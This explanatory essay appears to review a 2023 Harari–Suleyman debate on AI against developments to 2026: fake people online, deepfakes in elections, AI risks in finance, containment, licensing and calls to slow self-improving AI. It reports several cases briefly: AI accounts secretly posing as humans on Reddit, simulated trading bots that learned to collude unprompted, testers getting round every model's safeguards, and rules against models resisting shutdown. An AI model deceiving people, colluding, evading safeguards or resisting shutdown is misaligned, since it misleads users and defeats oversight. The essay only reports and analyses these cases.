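Harari welcomed the new voices but thought bots were a different matter, since they have no right to free speech. He also doubted that people had adapted, because he said people in the United States, Israel and to some extent Britain could no longer agree on who had won the last election. This answers Suleyman well, but it does not help Harari's case against AI, because Americans were disputing the 2020 result two years before ChatGPT came out. Harari admitted that he was not sure why trust was collapsing. Minton Beddoes said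 The Economist had recently concluded that AI would have a fairly small effect on elections in the short term because there was so little trust left to lose.

### Banning fake people

Suleyman said he was "completely with" Harari on a ban, and gave the example of a digital copy of Minton Beddoes talking nonsense on Twitter. But Harari was mainly worried about bots that pass for human beings who do not exist, which a law against copying real people would not cover.

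Legislators have dealt with both, mostly by requiring disclosure. Since 2019 California has banned the use of bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so part of the ban Harari called for in 2023 was already law there. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. People who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) must generally disclose that too. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties.

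American rules on copies of real people are patchier. In January 2024 a robocall used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters to skip the primary, and within weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that callers need consent to use AI voices. More than half the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down one of California's for violating the First Amendment. That amendment protects the people who run bots, even if bots themselves have no freedom of speech, as Harari said.

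A ban would also be harder to enforce than the comparison with money suggests. A central bank issues every genuine note and can build in features that are hard to copy, but no central body does the same for people. A website that wanted to keep out every bot would have to ask its users to prove they were human, perhaps with an identity document, and many would lose the anonymity they rely on. Without such checks, a ban would depend on the honesty of whoever runs the bots.

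Fake people can be hard to spot. In April 2025 the moderators of a debating forum on Reddit revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper the researchers reported that these comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones did.

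### AI in election campaigns

Suleyman also wanted to keep AI out of election campaigns, but American campaigners have used it anyway. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee posted a deepfake video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. It showed him saying a line about the government shutdown that he had given to a news outlet but never said on camera. A small label disclosed the use of AI.

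It is much harder to know whether such videos change votes. They are also quite different from what Harari feared, because even a party that posts a misleading video is a human participant in the conversation.

Suleyman's reason for a ban, that the models were still unreliable, does not apply to a case like this. The software did what the committee wanted, and more reliable models would make such videos easier to produce.

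### A financial crash that nobody understands

Harari turned to finance late in the debate, prompted by Suleyman's modern Turing test, in which an AI has to make money. He imagined an AI that understands the financial system better than most politicians and perhaps most bankers. It invents a new class of financial instruments that no human can understand because they rely on so much data and such complicated mathematics. The instruments make billions of dollars, then bring down the world economy, and no president or finance minister can find out what is going on.

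Minton Beddoes said it was easy to paint pictures that "make you want to jump off the nearest cliff", then went back to geopolitics, and Suleyman never answered.

Harari's evidence was the financial crisis of 2007–08. He blamed it on instruments that only a handful of mathematicians on Wall Street understood, "which is why nobody regulated them". He evidently meant collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sliced into safer and riskier parts) and credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults). He is right that very few people understood the risks. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that the rating agency Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

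But the swaps escaped regulation because of political decisions, not ignorance. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the federal commission that oversees futures trading, proposed examining rules for privately traded derivatives. The Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve publicly opposed her, and in 2000 Congress passed a law that kept most such contracts out of regulators' reach. The inquiry commission called that law a key turning point on the way to the crisis.

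This weakens Harari's scenario somewhat, because regulators can control an instrument without understanding it, for example by forbidding banks to hold anything that its seller cannot explain. It also strengthens the scenario, because Born lost to people who trusted the market and liked the profits, and an AI that had already made billions would have plenty of defenders too.

Harari's last step, in which officials cannot work out what has happened, has a small precedent. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs were on both sides of many of the trades. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and economists still argue about it.

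The Bank of England (2025) warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that many firms might rely on similar models and so buy and sell the same assets at the same time. It also said a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* that the authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage.

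Experiments suggest that AI traders could make markets work better or worse. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put trading programs that learn by trial and error into a simulated market. The programs learned to hold back from competing with one another, which raised their profits and made prices less informative, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic test of herd behaviour. The models followed the crowd less than human traders do, which might mean fewer bubbles, but instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

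No AI designed a new financial instrument in these studies, so they do not test Harari's scenario directly. They do suggest that he may have focused on too exotic a risk, since the programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market caused harm through ordinary trades.

A fall in technology share prices is a separate matter. Angelo reported that investors sold software shares heavily in February 2026 because they feared that AI would automate what those companies sell. A deep enough fall could hurt the wider economy, but it would be a familiar kind of crash that finance ministers could easily understand.

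## Can AI be contained, and can regulation keep pace?

A ban on fake people or on incomprehensible financial instruments needs a government strong enough to enforce it, but Suleyman thought distrust and polarisation were weakening governments.

### Two problems for weak governments

In the Economist debate, Suleyman said these governments faced two problems at once. Power was concentrating in the handful of private companies building the most capable models, while useful technology was getting cheaper and spreading, as it always does. He thought open models were about 12 to 18 months behind the best ones.

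Publishing a model's parameters reduces the big companies' control over AI, but nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. If only a few companies hold the best models, the models are easier to inspect, but those companies become more powerful. Suleyman didn't choose between the two approaches, though he was "a huge fan" of open source in its 2023 state because outside developers could try the models and see how hard it was to make them do anything terrible.

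The gap has narrowed since then. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, and in December 2026 the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still only some months behind. This limits what a company's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI keeps a dangerous ability out of its products and an open model offers it 15 months later, the safeguard has delayed access to that ability by 15 months. With the gap Epoch AI estimated, the delay would be about three months.

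Minton Beddoes asked what would stop an angry teenager in a small town from using an open model to shut down the local hospital. Suleyman said there was no easy answer "beyond surveilling the internet". He also said that a desktop DNA synthesiser, which costs about $20,000, might let someone with undergraduate training make something deadlier than Covid. That overstates what the machines can do, since they produce short strands of DNA, and turning those into a working virus takes a lot of skill. But he was right that the machines were getting cheaper and that people could buy them with little oversight.

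### If AI will spread, what is left to contain?

Suleyman said that over two to four decades the destiny of the technology "has to be proliferation", which is an odd claim from someone whose main proposal is containment. He replied that there was no contradiction in calling the spread of AI inevitable, and that containing centralised power was an equally big challenge. This reply is weak, because pointing to the problem of centralised power does not solve the problem of proliferation.

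Containment might mean slowing AI's spread and keeping a few of its most dangerous abilities out of most people's hands, roughly as governments have done with nuclear weapons. Physicists have understood the bomb for 80 years, yet only nine countries have it. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Training a frontier model needs many expensive chips, so governments can control that stage in a similar way, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips and copying it takes almost none.

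Two years later, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) used "containment" more narrowly, to mean securing and controlling an AI system. He used "alignment" to mean making the system care enough about humans not to harm them. He argued that a system that keeps improving would need both "constantly, in perpetuity". Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and someone would still have to deal with bad actors and "crazy garage tinkerers". In 2023 he had offered a list of things to do, but he now wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer.

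### What became of Suleyman's proposals

Minton Beddoes introduced that list as the ten-point plan from *The Coming Wave*. The book's ten steps are technical safety research, audits, choke points in the supply of key equipment, developers who take responsibility, companies with a purpose besides profit, governments able to regulate, international alliances, a culture that admits failure, popular movements, and making all of these work together. *The Coming Wave* suggests that companies spend at least 20% of their frontier research budgets on safety research. Suleyman covered about half of the steps in the debate. He left out choke points, although the United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

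Suleyman's first proposal was adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for example by getting it to explain how to build a chemical weapon. He wanted this done in the open. Two months after the debate, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States soon set up its own. They test some models before release, with the companies' agreement. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. So testing finds faults quite reliably, but the institute has no power to keep a faulty model off the market.

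Suleyman also wanted companies to share their safety failures, as airlines do. After a serious incident, investigators study the flight recorder and the whole industry learns from what they find. But he noted that safety would become "an asset", which a company might want to keep to itself. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* says Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it had superhuman reliability. That demand gives companies a commercial reason to make their models safer, but no reason to help their rivals do the same.

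California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The reports go to officials, so competitors may learn little from them. Aviation also has independent investigators. In AI, the company that built the model has often explained what went wrong itself, as Anthropic did with its 2026 break-ins.

Suleyman's third and toughest proposal was to require licences, audits and independent oversight for companies that experimented with autonomy or recursive self-improvement. He compared this to the licensing of nuclear technology. The proposal was hard to reconcile with his own forecast that an AI would do most of the work of building a business "autonomously" by 2028. Companies now sell AI agents to any paying customer.

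The United States has come closer to licensing AI models than its laws suggest. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump asked for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

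The episode suggests that Suleyman underrated the nation state, at least the American one. The government quickly switched off a leading company's best products. It could not have done the same to an open-weight model, so his second problem remains.

### Europe's tiers and the expert panels

Suleyman called the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, "very sensible". The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, banning a few, such as social scoring, and placing strict duties on others, such as screening job applicants. Suleyman said it ruled out certain capabilities, but the Act mostly regulates how people use AI and does not ban autonomy or recursive self-improvement.

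A model like GPT-4 fits this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem or reject a job applicant. Legislators therefore added separate duties for general-purpose models late in the process. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose duties in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

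His last proposal was for an expert panel, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that would establish what AI can do and leave policy to others. Governments have done most of what he asked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led two editions of an International AI Safety Report, in January 2025 and February 2026, and the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

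But Suleyman wanted his panel to have "an investigatory power", and neither of these can demand to see a company's unreleased models. The IPCC has never needed such a power because it reviews published research on a climate that any scientist can measure. Much of the important evidence about AI is held by a few companies, so his panel would need powers closer to those of a nuclear inspector.

Suleyman seemed to understand this, and offered to open his own company to experts. If they were trusted and impartial, he said, "without question, we would grant complete access". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar commitment, promising independent evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee. Suleyman was more hesitant this time. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that the obstacles he listed included finding a neutral third party, defining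 what the evaluators would do, setting a start date and settling details with regulators. His 2023 offer had also depended on finding someone impartial, so he has not exactly gone back on it, but three years later he still listed this as an obstacle. Microsoft's own chief executive, Satya Nadella, sounded more enthusiastic. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reports his support for the idea.

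### Harari's living institutions

Harari wanted to start with "living institutions" that could understand and react to fast developments, rather than with rigid rules of the "you should do this, you shouldn't do that" kind. He said only the companies building AI really understood it, while most governments seemed "quite clueless" and universities had far less money and talent. The new institutions would need skilled staff, money, technology and the public's trust, and he said he didn't know whether we could create them.

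The record since 2023 gives Harari good evidence that fixed rules lag behind the technology. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's law uses the same threshold. Legislators chose that number to catch the most powerful models, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not exceed it, despite being highly capable. An institution with the authority to revise the test could have done so without waiting for a legislature to amend the law.

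Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the closest thing to what Harari described. It hired researchers from the leading companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and became its chief scientist. Irving has since co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, which shows that a public body may struggle to keep such people. The institute also depends on companies' goodwill. The US Commerce Department has the power that the institute lacks, but The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes it harder to earn the trust that Harari thought essential.

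Even a good institution in London might have little influence. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation is urgent but that Europe will have to follow the United States' lead.

### The arms race

Harari thought an arms race between states would make containment "almost impossible". The same objection counts against his own proposal for new institutions, since an institution in one country cannot restrain a laboratory in another.

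Minton Beddoes raised the same difficulty with Suleyman, asking whether it was sensible for a country to rule out a capability if the other side would not. Suleyman said the West had to decide on its values and stand behind them, and must avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each side takes a risk because the other does. He admitted that this did not resolve the problem that others would go ahead anyway. His example was lethal autonomous weapons, which he said the UN had been negotiating over for more than 20 years while barely agreeing on a definition. The talks were about ten years old, but his pessimism was reasonable. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules. They have two years and have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

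Rivals sometimes agree on narrow points. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Amodei's September plan also started with a narrow measure, a joint ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, because no government gains from an engineered plague.

Near the end, both men supported what Harari called "a coalition of the willing", in which countries that want rules adopt them without waiting for the rest. Harari's example was a ban on bots that pose as people. It suits the argument well because a country that enforces the ban protects its own public debate whatever other countries do. Suleyman gave similar examples, such as the absence of self-flying drones in London. He said the technology existed but society had not accepted it.

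The argument is much weaker for the dangers that worried Suleyman most. A country's strict laws cannot keep out an engineered virus or an AI that has got out of control. A coalition can work against these dangers only if it includes every country able to cause the disaster, including at least China and the United States.

### Recursive self-improvement and the call to slow down

In 2023 Suleyman counted recursive self-improvement among the "pretty dangerous capabilities". He described it as an AI setting its own goals, acquiring resources and updating its own code. He thought companies that wanted to try it should expect licences and audits.

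By November 2025 Suleyman was pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quotes him as saying that performance gains would come from it and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". No regulator licensed such work at the time. Yet according to Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, he told Semafor around the same time that his kind of superintelligence could not have the capacity to improve itself. Perhaps he meant that AI may help to build better AI as long as people approve each step, in which case safety depends on how carefully they check.

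Many people in the industry now share his earlier worry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

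Much of this is what Suleyman asked for in 2023, but it is still only a proposal. The 90-day waiting period is about as long as the lead over open-weight models on Epoch AI's estimate, so a company that waited might find that its rivals had caught up. The rule would have to cover those rivals too. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. His complaint has some merit, since large companies can afford audits that small ones cannot, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real.

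Suleyman has moved towards supporting a slowdown, with conditions. In November 2025 he told Axios that he and his colleagues were "accelerationists" who wanted technology to go as fast as possible within constraints. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports his pledge not to continue developing a system that "has the potential to run away from us". In September 2026 he told Herrera it was time for companies to coordinate by telling responsible third parties how capable their models were. He would not say whether Microsoft was joining a safety pact. By 30 November he was blunter. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies should not build an AI they cannot align, and "should stop entirely".

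Taken literally, this would stop a good deal of work now. In 2025, while setting up a team to build superintelligence, Suleyman wrote that nobody had a reassuring answer on how to control it. He defends the project by saying that Microsoft will build systems for particular fields, such as medicine, which he says pose "less severe" problems of alignment and containment. That is easier to believe of a system that diagnoses diseases than of the general-purpose AI companion he also wants everyone to have.

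His condition also needs a test, and the companies do not agree on one. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports Suleyman's warning that Anthropic's way of training its models could make AI impossible to control. Anthropic presumably disagrees. In a June 2026 podcast interview that Reed summarises, Irving says the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence for the step beyond human-level AI. Without that evidence, each company can honestly conclude that its own models are the controllable ones.

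### Why carry on?

Although Suleyman warned about AI, he was building it to show, with the chatbot Pi, that a safe product was possible. He said Pi did not produce the racist and toxic rants that chatbots had produced two years earlier. He also said of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, that "none of those work" on Pi.

This is a reasonable motive, but Pi was weak evidence. It was a friendly conversationalist that did not write code or carry out tasks, so it avoided most of the dangers of the systems Suleyman was predicting. His claim about jailbreaks concerned his own company's product, and it was probably too strong, given what the British institute later found in every system it tested. Pi also did not show that a cautious company could keep up. Six months after the debate, Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft, and Inflection turned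 to selling software to businesses.

Two months before the debate, Suleyman's company, Inflection, and six others made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Suleyman told Minton Beddoes that such promises were only partly reassuring, "maybe not even reassuring at all", but that they were the right first step while AI had not yet done large-scale harm.

Companies have since made these promises more detailed. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates dangerous capabilities in the company's models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and the rating determines the safeguards. In September 2026 Microsoft added a draft code of conduct meant for models from 2027 onwards. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and reportedly forbids the models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop,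 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

These are sensible rules, and Microsoft has asked the public to comment on them. But Microsoft sets the grading scale, grades its own models and decides what happens when one does badly. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* reports Suleyman's estimate that competing at the frontier will cost hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade. A company that has spent that much will find it very hard to give its best model a failing grade. Suleyman has responded that Microsoft has a reputation for being careful, but that gives outsiders little assurance.

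Harari closed by wishing that people would invest as much in their own minds as in AI. In terms of money, this is a strange request, because the world already spends far more on education than on AI. UNESCO put yearly education spending at $4.7 trillion in 2018, many times what anyone was spending on AI when he spoke. Harari evidently meant something narrower, since he spoke of developing "our own consciousness", but he did not say what the money should be spent on.
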